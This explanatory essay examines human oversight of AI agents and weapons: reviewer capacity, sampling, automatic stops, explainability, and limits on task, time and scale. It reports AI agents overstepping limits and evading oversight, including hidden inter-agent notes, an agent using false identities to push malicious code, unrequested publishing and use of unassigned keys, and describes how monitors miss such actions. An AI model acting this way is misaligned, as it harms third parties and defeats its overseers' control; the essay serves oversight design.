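The number of reviewers needed follows from a general result about queues that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. A thousand decisions a day is about 42 an hour. If each review takes half an hour, about 21 people must be reviewing at all times. If each takes 20 seconds, the time Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target from the Lavender system, one person would be busy less than a quarter of the time.

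The formula gives an average, so a real organisation needs more people. Keeping 21 reviewers on duty day and night takes about 88 employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Decisions also arrive unevenly. A team sized for the average hour falls behind in a busy one and has almost no spare time to catch up, so its members are likely to shorten their reviews.

A very small team can do little at this pace. If the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian harm team had tried to look at all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each.

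A company with AI agents can reach much higher numbers. Take a fleet of 200 agents, each of which performs one action a minute. Together they perform 12,000 actions an hour:

| What people review | Reviews per hour | Time for each | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12,000 | 1 minute | 200 |
| Every action, at a glance | 12,000 | 5 seconds | 17 |
| A random 1% | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 |
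| Only the gravest 0.2% | 24 | 10 minutes | 4 |

At one minute per action, the company needs one reviewer for each agent and saves very little labour. This gives it a strong incentive to choose the second row, where 17 people formally review everything but probably notice very little. In the last two rows, fewer people can look properly at each case they review, but nobody sees the other actions before they take effect.

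### Sampling, batches and delays

Random sampling is good at finding faults that recur. If one in every thousand of the fleet's actions is harmful in the same way, the fault occurs 12 times an hour. A 1% sample has an even chance of including one within about six hours, and a 95% chance within about 25. That is quick enough for badly worded emails. But if an agent deletes a customer database once, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it, and even if the sample includes it, the data will already be gone.

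A company that instead reviews only the work it considers risky depends on judging the risk correctly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. For months beforehand, the agents had left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI has since had software monitor far more of this work and escalate suspicious cases. The extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It makes sense to combine automated checks on everything with reviews of a random sample to show what those checks miss.

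In batch review, a person approves many similar actions together, such as 500 refunds after a cancelled concert. This saves time if the refunds are alike, but one sent to the wrong account is easy to overlook. The agent could issue 20 refunds first and wait while somebody checks that the money arrived. The reviewer should also see unusual items separately, such as any refund larger than the ticket price.

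Delays are useful before irreversible actions. A company can hold every account deletion in a queue for 24 hours without hiring anyone, because the wait takes up no reviewer's time. But the delay achieves nothing if nobody checks the queue. It helps most if the system also notifies the person affected, since a customer who learns that her account will close tomorrow can spot a mistake faster than any reviewer.

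Small steps can also add up to something irreversible. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each use of a tool is scored from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to undo. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In the paper's worked example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a shared limit of 25, so the group may have to pause before every drone has used its own allowance. The idea would suit office agents too, but so far it rests on an imagined mission. Somebody would also have to score the steps sensibly, and the same step, such as sending an email, may be harmless or disastrous depending on its content.

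### Automatic stops

Stock markets have decades of experience with machines that trade faster than anyone can supervise. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall does so again. A 20% fall closes the exchanges for the day. Regulators introduced the first version of these rules after the crash of October 1987. Because the thresholds are set in advance, no official has to decide during a panic whether to halt trading.

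Even a short halt can help. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two US regulators, describes how an automatic mechanism paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them later traded for a cent. Similarly, if a company stops one agent, others may continue to act on instructions that agent has already sent them.

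Halts can also backfire. China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the markets early twice. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

Agents have no equivalent of a share index. A company would have to choose its own triggers, such as records deleted per hour or money spent. These are easy to count, but they will miss harm that does not change the numbers, such as a single leaked document.

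OpenAI has built a stop of this kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its models train, undergo tests or process data, and that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks what the job is doing and can raise an alert or pause it directly. Once Control Room marks a job as stopped, the job's next request to the model is refused. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, which arises because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the jobs it covers lose access to the model until it is working again. It covers all research jobs that use frontier models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

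In 35 seconds, the fleet of 200 agents would perform about 117 more actions, far fewer than it could perform before anyone decides to stop it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm. A fleet that kept running for those 30 minutes would perform 6,000 actions. The agents that used the hidden message board had months to act. Faster detection would therefore reduce harm much more than a faster switch. Halting a model's output also does not recall an email, and it may not end a program that an agent has already started.

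Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a slow response stops the process. This is a great advantage over a Patriot battery in automatic mode, where a slow or distracted operator in effect approves the shot. A warship under attack could not default to inaction, because that may sink it. Most office work can wait, although designers must make sure that an agent does not stop halfway through a transfer and leave the records in disorder.

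### Can anyone afford to be slower?

Commanders and companies often reply that slower review would give their rivals an advantage. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) calls speed one of the main drivers of battlefield success and identifies data processing as a central bottleneck. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but it did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says hurt its competitive position.

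The argument is convincing for missile defence but much less so for attacks on buildings. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose when to attack. Surprise may require striking 1,000 targets in one day, but people could review them before the war began. Ten people spending half an hour on each target would finish in 50 working hours, a little over a week. They would have to check for new information shortly before the attack, and targets that move need a different procedure.

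Careful review would also have been possible once the war was under way. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. Spending half an hour on each would require about seven reviewers on duty around the clock, and spending five hours on each would require about 71. More than 100,000 people use Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Few of them are qualified to assess targets, but a military of that size could train several hundred if it thought the work important enough.

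The benefit of speed can also run out. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Feldstein believes that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. This weakens the claim that every hour saved on review was worth the risk, though Iran might have done more damage if the strikes had been slower.

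Companies can answer much of this objection by delaying only a few serious actions. In the fleet of agents, 24 actions an hour would wait for a person and the other 11,976 would go ahead. Competitors who skipped this check would gain little, unless the delayed actions held up everything else. Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's monitoring, put a company at a greater disadvantage, but a rule that applies to every company can remove it. Trading halts, for example, stop every trader at once, so no firm loses business by obeying.

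This solution fits targeting less well because every strike may kill someone. The military could still reserve the longest reviews for targets with old intelligence or with homes nearby. The Minab site would have passed quickly on its "military" label, but the age of its record would have triggered a longer review. If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed a warning and its users carried on. Because people can click past a warning, the software should instead block the target until a named officer has looked at recent images and confirmed that it is still military.

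Davidovic raises an objection that giving officers more time would not resolve. She argues that if armed forces use agents built on language models to combine battlefield data, the agents will decide what information to seek and how to interpret it. An officer who spent half an hour reviewing the result would still be reviewing information the agent had already selected and interpreted. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for this work in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Her objection is strongest when the officer sees only the agent's summary, and weaker when independent evidence is available. In Minab, for example, anyone who opened the 2018 satellite image could have seen the playground.

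## Can people oversee AI systems that no one can explain?

More time helps an overseer only if they can use it to learn something useful. The engineers who train a large AI model can look up every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Whether that rules out oversight depends on what the overseer needs to understand.

### Four kinds of understanding

Consider a bank's system that blocks card payments when they look like fraud. The employee who oversees it might want to understand:

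- its mechanism, meaning how the calculations inside it turn the details of a payment into a fraud score;
- the reason for an output, such as why it blocked one customer's hotel bill;
- its behaviour in given conditions, such as how often it blocks honest payments from abroad;
- its likely failures, such as a rush of wrong blocks when the school holidays begin and thousands of customers travel at once.

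People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Most drivers know that a car takes longer to stop on ice, though few could explain how the brakes work. An engineer may know the fraud system's design well and still be surprised by how it behaves during the school holidays. Even someone who knows a system's behaviour well may not understand its failures. For example, a bank can measure that one block in five is a mistake without knowing which customers are wrongly blocked.

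Systems are also opaque for different reasons. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* lists intentional concealment, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how models compute and how people think, and expects all three to affect military AI. A contract that gives the buyer access to the maker's documents can reduce concealment, and training users can make up for their lack of knowledge. Neither removes the mismatch, which makes the systems opaque even to their designers.

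### The Red Cross test

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons if "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It was still calling for a ban on unpredictable weapons in August 2026, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact moment of the strike, so a commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is possible only if the commander can foresee what will trigger the weapon.

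Customary law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that an opaque weapon can fall into this category, because using a weapon whose design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output is "tantamount to blind firing". The problem may arise during the legal review, on the battlefield or both. Weapons that keep learning after activation cause particular concern, because they may apply force in ways that nobody foresaw when the attack began. So do complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander could predict only as a range of probabilities.

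The wording of the test varies even within the position paper. The recommendation that follows the legal analysis covers a weapon's "effects", while the executive summary covers its "functioning and effects". Tests can show a weapon's effects, but understanding its functioning takes some knowledge of the mechanism, so the summary's wording could rule out most weapons that depend on large neural networks. The summary also has "or explained" where the recommendation has "and explained". With "and", a weapon fails if it misses any of the three requirements, but with "or", a government could argue that the ban covers only weapons that miss all three. A thoroughly tested weapon that nobody can explain might therefore be legal under one version and illegal under the other.

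The word "sufficiently" is also open to dispute. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, observes that there are no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand these systems, and that off-the-shelf technology makes the systems harder to understand.

The UN experts' draft at least identifies who needs an explanation. Under the 2025 text, quoted by the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), a weapon's effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the elements in the latest draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations in 2027, though it recommended additions such as a ban on weapons that target people directly.

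The position paper does not cover software that only advises people, such as the Maven targeting system. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to apply the test to civilian AI, where a system's advice often decides the outcome.

Explanations also matter after something has gone wrong. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that it is easier to hold people to account for using a technology when its workings are intelligible. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, commanders who cannot account for an AI system's conclusion may be unable to give the justification that their doctrine requires. A test record can support a decision to use a system, but it may not explain to a bereaved family why the system targeted their house.

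### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the value of explanations is "aimed primarily at designers and troubleshooters", and that explanations do much less for the people who deploy a system in combat.

He begins with weapons that contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals. The crew needs to know when the missile works and when it doesn't. With that knowledge, they can use it responsibly even if they can't repair or redesign it.

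More advanced weapons may be truly opaque. If one operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every combination of target, angle, light and temperature the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

If somebody does supervise the weapon, a poor explanation can mislead them. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced two heatmaps of a photograph of a dog. One marked the areas that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other marked those for a transverse flute. The two heatmaps were almost the same, but a supervisor who saw only the first would probably have found it reassuring.

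A soldier under fire has no time to read fuller explanations. Wood also worries that officials might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that someone trained on one explainable system can operate another.

Wood prefers "handlers", who would train with one system or a small group of systems and stay with it, as handlers of combat dogs do. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but its handler can usually tell what it is about to do. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it first. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but that would not help someone who had never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general better than a handler does and still be worse at predicting what the handler's dog will do.

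Wood has conditional prediction in mind. Someone who sends a drone to map unknown tunnels cannot know what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but they can know what it will do if it meets a particular obstacle. Wood accepts that a well-made AI system will be "generally predictable, but capable of acting unpredictably", and he expects the handler to recognise the situations where that might happen.

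Wood and the Red Cross both object to weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee, but they disagree about whether a weapon with foreseeable effects must also be explainable. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test widely and set their weapons to hold fire when in doubt. He leaves aside weapons that learn in the field, and in his later paper he doubts that anyone should deploy them. In that paper he also accepts that unpredictability may breach the rule of distinction, although he denies that it removes human control.

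One of Wood's examples is weaker than he suggests. He attributes the 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner to failures of teamwork, overconfidence in the Vincennes's combat system and a poor interface, and argues that explainable software would not have addressed these causes. But if the system classified the airliner correctly, as Kahn and colleagues report, a display that clearly showed why it did so might have given the crew a reason to stop.

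### Dogs, subordinates and software

Commanders also rely on people whose minds they cannot inspect, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. It would be odd to require software to have a kind of self-knowledge that officers lack. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

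However, a commander has other grounds for trusting an officer. The two have had similar training, and the officer has learned much about what the organisation values without anyone writing it down. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has had no such professional upbringing. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but fails to serve the driver's wider plan of getting home safely rather than quickly. Testing each manoeuvre separately could miss this failure.

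The comparison with dogs fits a narrow weapon better than it fits a general-purpose AI model. A dog has a few tasks and changes little from month to month. An AI provider may replace a model with a new version, and staff who are used to the old one may then misjudge the new one. A dog's mistake happens in one place, but thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. People also use one model for contracts, code and medical questions, and a good record in one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

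Later work supports this caution. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The same must be true of defences, including the one that compares opaque weapons to dogs.

Handlers also need years in the same job. The US Army moved its Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and few companies plan for an employee to spend years working with one version of an AI system.

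### Can a test record replace an explanation?

A clean test record puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. A company that runs 1,000 cases a day could still see a failure almost daily. The calculation also assumes that the cases in use resemble the tests, which is no longer true when conditions change.

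In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial sepsis warning system on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the system gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% its developer had reported. At the recommended alert level, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

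Wong and colleagues found this out without an explanation of how the system works. New tests can therefore substitute for an explanation if the user suspects that conditions have changed and has time to run them. A hospital usually has that time, but a commander whose enemy deployed a new kind of decoy overnight probably does not.

Sometimes people can find a problem with a model only by knowing how it works. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which used readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have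 withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive.

More tests on the same records would have confirmed the rule. The researchers noticed it because they could read the model, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same rule, or a worse one, unnoticed. They did this before any clinician used the system, which fits Wood's view of who benefits most from explanations.

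### What the AI Act requires an overseer to interpret

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

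These items cover the system's behaviour and likely failures. The requirement on explaining outputs is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability can arguably omit that description, as long as deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". This does not require anyone to invent new tools. Interpreting an output can be much easier than explaining it. A recruiter who knows that a score of 80 means "similar to past applicants who reached an interview" can interpret the score without knowing why this applicant received it.

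Neither article requires the overseer to understand the mechanism. The Act puts that information in technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities and which includes the system's general logic and main design choices. This division is reasonable and resembles Wood's.

The Act is less consistent about people subject to a decision. If a provider's system cannot show what drove its ranking of job applicants, an employer may owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86 that the provider never gave the employer.

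### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Two experiments from 2021 gave early reasons to doubt that explanations help people oversee AI. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

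In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Participants who were shown a simple model's whole calculation were better at predicting the model's estimates than those who could not see it. But they were worse at noticing when the model badly mispriced an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

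Later studies have mostly confirmed these doubts, with some useful exceptions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heatmaps of what the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

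*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar result. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

Explanations help when they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes and an AI system that suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation let people check the suggested exit much faster than they could find the exit themselves, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

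The same seems to hold for language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself.

Companies can apply this to AI agents. Before an agent deletes a file as a duplicate, it can show a supervisor both files side by side, so that she can check in seconds that they match. If it only reports the reason after deleting the file, she learns only what the agent claims. Many mistakes cannot be caught this quickly, and in those cases a fluent explanation may do more harm than no explanation.

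### The tools in December 2026

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model's internal activity produces its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its account was as unreliable as the shoppers' account of the stockings. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

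In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve and is now turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made better progress, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alert from such a monitor gives an outside overseer good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alert does little to show that nothing is wrong.

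Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check these steps for signs of trouble. These steps are easier to read than the model's internal activity, but they may leave out something that affected the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may differ from these two, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

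### Who can understand what

| | Front-line operator | Developer or evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Practically none | Partial, through interpretability research |
| Reason for an output | Only where there is evidence to check | Partial, after investigation |
| Behaviour in given conditions | Good for familiar tasks, with practice | Good across many conditions, through tests |
| Likely failures | Common and local ones | Rare ones, through tests on a large scale |

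An operator sees too few cases to learn about rare failures from her own experience. If she reviews 50 cases a day, she sees about 11,000 in a working year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases would turn up about once that year, and she might not recognise it. A developer can run a million tests, or collect reports from thousands of customers and notice that the same fault keeps appearing. The operator has to rely on the developer, or on an independent evaluator, to tell her about such faults.

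An operator also knows things that the developer does not. A recruiter who understands foreign qualifications may notice that a tool scores nurses badly if they trained abroad, while its developers never thought about those qualifications. Providers therefore need a way to hear from operators. They should also warn operators before a new version changes the behaviour operators have learned to expect.

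People can oversee a system that no one can explain when the task is narrow, the conditions are stable and somebody can correct mistakes. The bank can run its fraud system this way because it can measure wrong blocks every day and reverse them with a phone call. If the conditions are new and a mistake would be permanent, a good record elsewhere is not enough. If neither the provider nor an evaluator can tell the overseer how the system behaves in those conditions, she should decide not to use the system, as Article 14 allows.

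## Can limits on task, time, place and scale replace constant supervision?

A supervisor who cannot explain a system or keep pace with it can still limit in advance what it can do. She can set what it may act on, where, for how long, how often and in what circumstances, then let it work within those limits. Employers do this with fuel cards that work only at petrol stations and only up to a monthly amount. They do not approve each tank of petrol, because the card limits what a careless or dishonest driver can spend.

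Armed forces have long controlled autonomous weapons by limiting their task, time, place and scale, usually with an operator watching as well. Such limits are attractive for AI agents because they don't take up a reviewer's time while the agent works.

### The Red Cross limits

The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all the others, the ICRC (2021) recommended a combination of binding limits on:

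- the type of target, for example only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars and warships;
- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects.

It also recommended requirements for effective human supervision and for the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC argues that a commander can foresee every possible strike only under strict constraints, which reduce the number of possible outcomes.

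A limit on targets keeps the commander's forecast valid for longer. A military radar will still be a military radar in an hour, but it is less certain that a truck is in military use. Soldiers and civilians in the same area may drive identical trucks, and soldiers may abandon a truck between launch and strike.

A limit on duration leaves less time for conditions to change. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that a civilian vehicle enters the area. A forecast that the area will stay empty then has a 98% chance of being right for one hour, but only a 62% chance for a day. A limit on area also helps, because the commander has to know what is on all of the ground covered, and a circle with ten times the radius covers a hundred times as much.

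A limit on scale restricts how often one wrong assumption can cause harm. If the target profile also matches a type of bus, a weapon that can strike 50 times may destroy many buses before anyone notices, but a weapon limited to one strike may destroy only one. Limits on the situation of use address the same mistake by keeping the weapon away from buses, for example by allowing its use only on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas.

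These limits are practical for at least some weapons. In 2021 the ICRC found that most autonomous weapons operated in autonomous mode only for short periods and away from civilians. Many were fixed in place, and almost all had an operator who could intervene in real time. But the ICRC saw armed forces and manufacturers moving towards mobile weapons that cover wider areas, including cities, for longer.

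Landmines show why one or two limits are not enough. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A mine is tightly limited in area and scale because it stays where soldiers put it and explodes once, but it can stay active for decades and kill a farmer long after the war. Many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's 2026 list of restrictions for autonomous weapons includes self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

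The ICRC proposes limits partly to make supervision feasible, not to replace it. An operator can follow a few strikes in a small area much more easily than many strikes across a province. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, argues more explicitly that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. Limits are based on a forecast, so someone still has to notice when events have made the forecast wrong.

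### Stop or ask the operator

The US Department of Defense directive requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant environmental and operational limits consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must stop or request input from its operator.

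The directive sets no maximum for the limits, so a commander who intended a weapon to search an entire province for a week could satisfy the clause. The ICRC, by contrast, wants binding law to restrict what a commander may choose.

The weapon must also detect when it has reached a limit. This is easy for time, because a clock is hard to interfere with. It is harder for area, because an enemy can jam the weapon's positioning signals, and hardest for a condition such as the absence of civilians, which a sensor may not recognise. Contacting the operator also requires a working radio link. The ICRC lists the ability to continue an attack without communications as one of the military attractions of autonomy, so a force that follows the clause gives up some of that advantage.

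Some AI agents have a similar pause. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring software can pause a long agent session so that the user can review the case and decide whether the agent should continue. OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This monitor reacts to suspicious behaviour, while the directive requires a weapon to stop at the agreed limit even if everything looks normal. An agent could have both kinds of pause, as long as they are rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

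### The same limits for an AI agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses AI agents to buy spare parts for its machines. It could adapt the military limits as follows:

| Limit on a weapon | Limit on an agent | Example for the purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Permitted tools and data | Order from approved suppliers and read stock records; no access to email |
| Duration | Session length | Four hours, after which all permissions lapse |
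| Area | Network boundary | Connections only to the suppliers' sites and the stock database |
| Scale | Number of copies and spending cap | 20 copies, each able to spend €500 per session |
| Situation of use | Excluded settings | No purchases of safety equipment |

The effect of the first limit depends on how much each permitted tool can do. An ordering form that accepts only approved suppliers is a narrow tool, but a web browser lets an agent read, write, register and pay almost anywhere. A company that permits a browser limits the agent very little unless it also restricts which sites the browser can reach.

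Data can change status in the same way as the truck. A company may let an agent delete old drafts from a shared folder, then learn that some of them are now evidence in a court case. The agent would still have permission to delete them, even though the company gave that permission on the assumption that nobody needed the drafts. Files the agent created an hour ago are safer to delete because nobody else is likely to need them.

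An agent can do more in an hour than a person can, so a limit on the number of actions may be more useful than a limit on hours. The company should also count copies of the agent centrally, in case an agent with permission to start other programs launches more agents.

Excluded settings are mostly the company's responsibility. A purchasing agent may not be able to tell that a valve belongs to a sprinkler system, so someone who knows the factory has to mark such parts in the catalogue before the agents start.

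### How large can the loss be?

When an agent's mistakes cost money, a company can estimate the worst case with a simple formula:

largest loss before a stop = agents × actions per hour × value per action × hours to detection

Twenty purchasing agents that each make six purchases an hour, at up to €200 per purchase, can lose €12,000 if somebody stops them after half an hour. Two hundred such agents that run for eight hours before anyone notices can lose €1.92 million. The second loss is 160 times as large because there are ten times as many agents and they run for 16 times as long.

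The company can reduce whichever of the four factors is cheapest to reduce. If it kept all 200 agents but detected the fault within half an hour, the largest loss would be €120,000. If it kept eight-hour detection but used only 20 agents, the largest loss would be €192,000. A stop like OpenAI's, which takes up to 35 seconds, would add very little to either loss.

A spending cap limits losses even if nobody detects the fault. With a cap of €500 per agent per session, 20 agents can lose at most €10,000 per session, and 200 agents at most €100,000. This is the best argument that limits can replace constant supervision. If the company can afford to lose €10,000, nobody needs to watch the 20 agents all day.

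This holds only if the cap stays in place. If a new session starts automatically every four hours, the agents receive a new allowance each time, and a fault that starts on Friday evening can use up 15 or 16 allowances by Monday morning. The payment system must also enforce the €200 maximum. If the maximum appears only in the agent's instructions, the formula gives only an estimate, and one bad purchase could exceed it.

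The formula counts every purchase as a total loss, which usually overstates the damage because the company can return many of the parts. But it can also greatly understate the damage. A wrong valve that costs €40 could flood a workshop, and some of the worst things an agent can do involve no purchase.

### A test with live internet access

A test in July 2026 produced harmful behaviour that a spending cap would have done little to prevent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models.

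In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations a total of 19 times. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and says it does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

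The unwanted actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Detection may therefore have taken up to three days. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

The harm of deceiving a volunteer has no price, so it would not appear in the loss formula. It is safer to remove an agent's ability to cause this kind of harm. Agents that only needed to download tools could have had access to a list of download sites and no way to write to anyone.

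Each step in the most serious case also looked fairly ordinary on its own. Programmers create accounts, propose changes to public software and write to maintainers every day. A list of permitted actions might well have allowed all three, but the harm came from combining them. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Limiting the number of copies therefore protects less if the copies can build on each other's work.

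A similar problem arose that summer, when OpenAI agents searched US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. A user who asked for a search had not agreed to have the results published. The irreversibility budget proposed for military agents, which adds up small steps, could catch some combinations of searching and posting, but only if someone had given posting a high score.

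An agent's permissions can also grow. In the same set of incidents, agents found developer keys that nobody had assigned to them and used the keys to reach Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. OpenAI describes a milder case in which a model started a session with wider permissions than its task needed.

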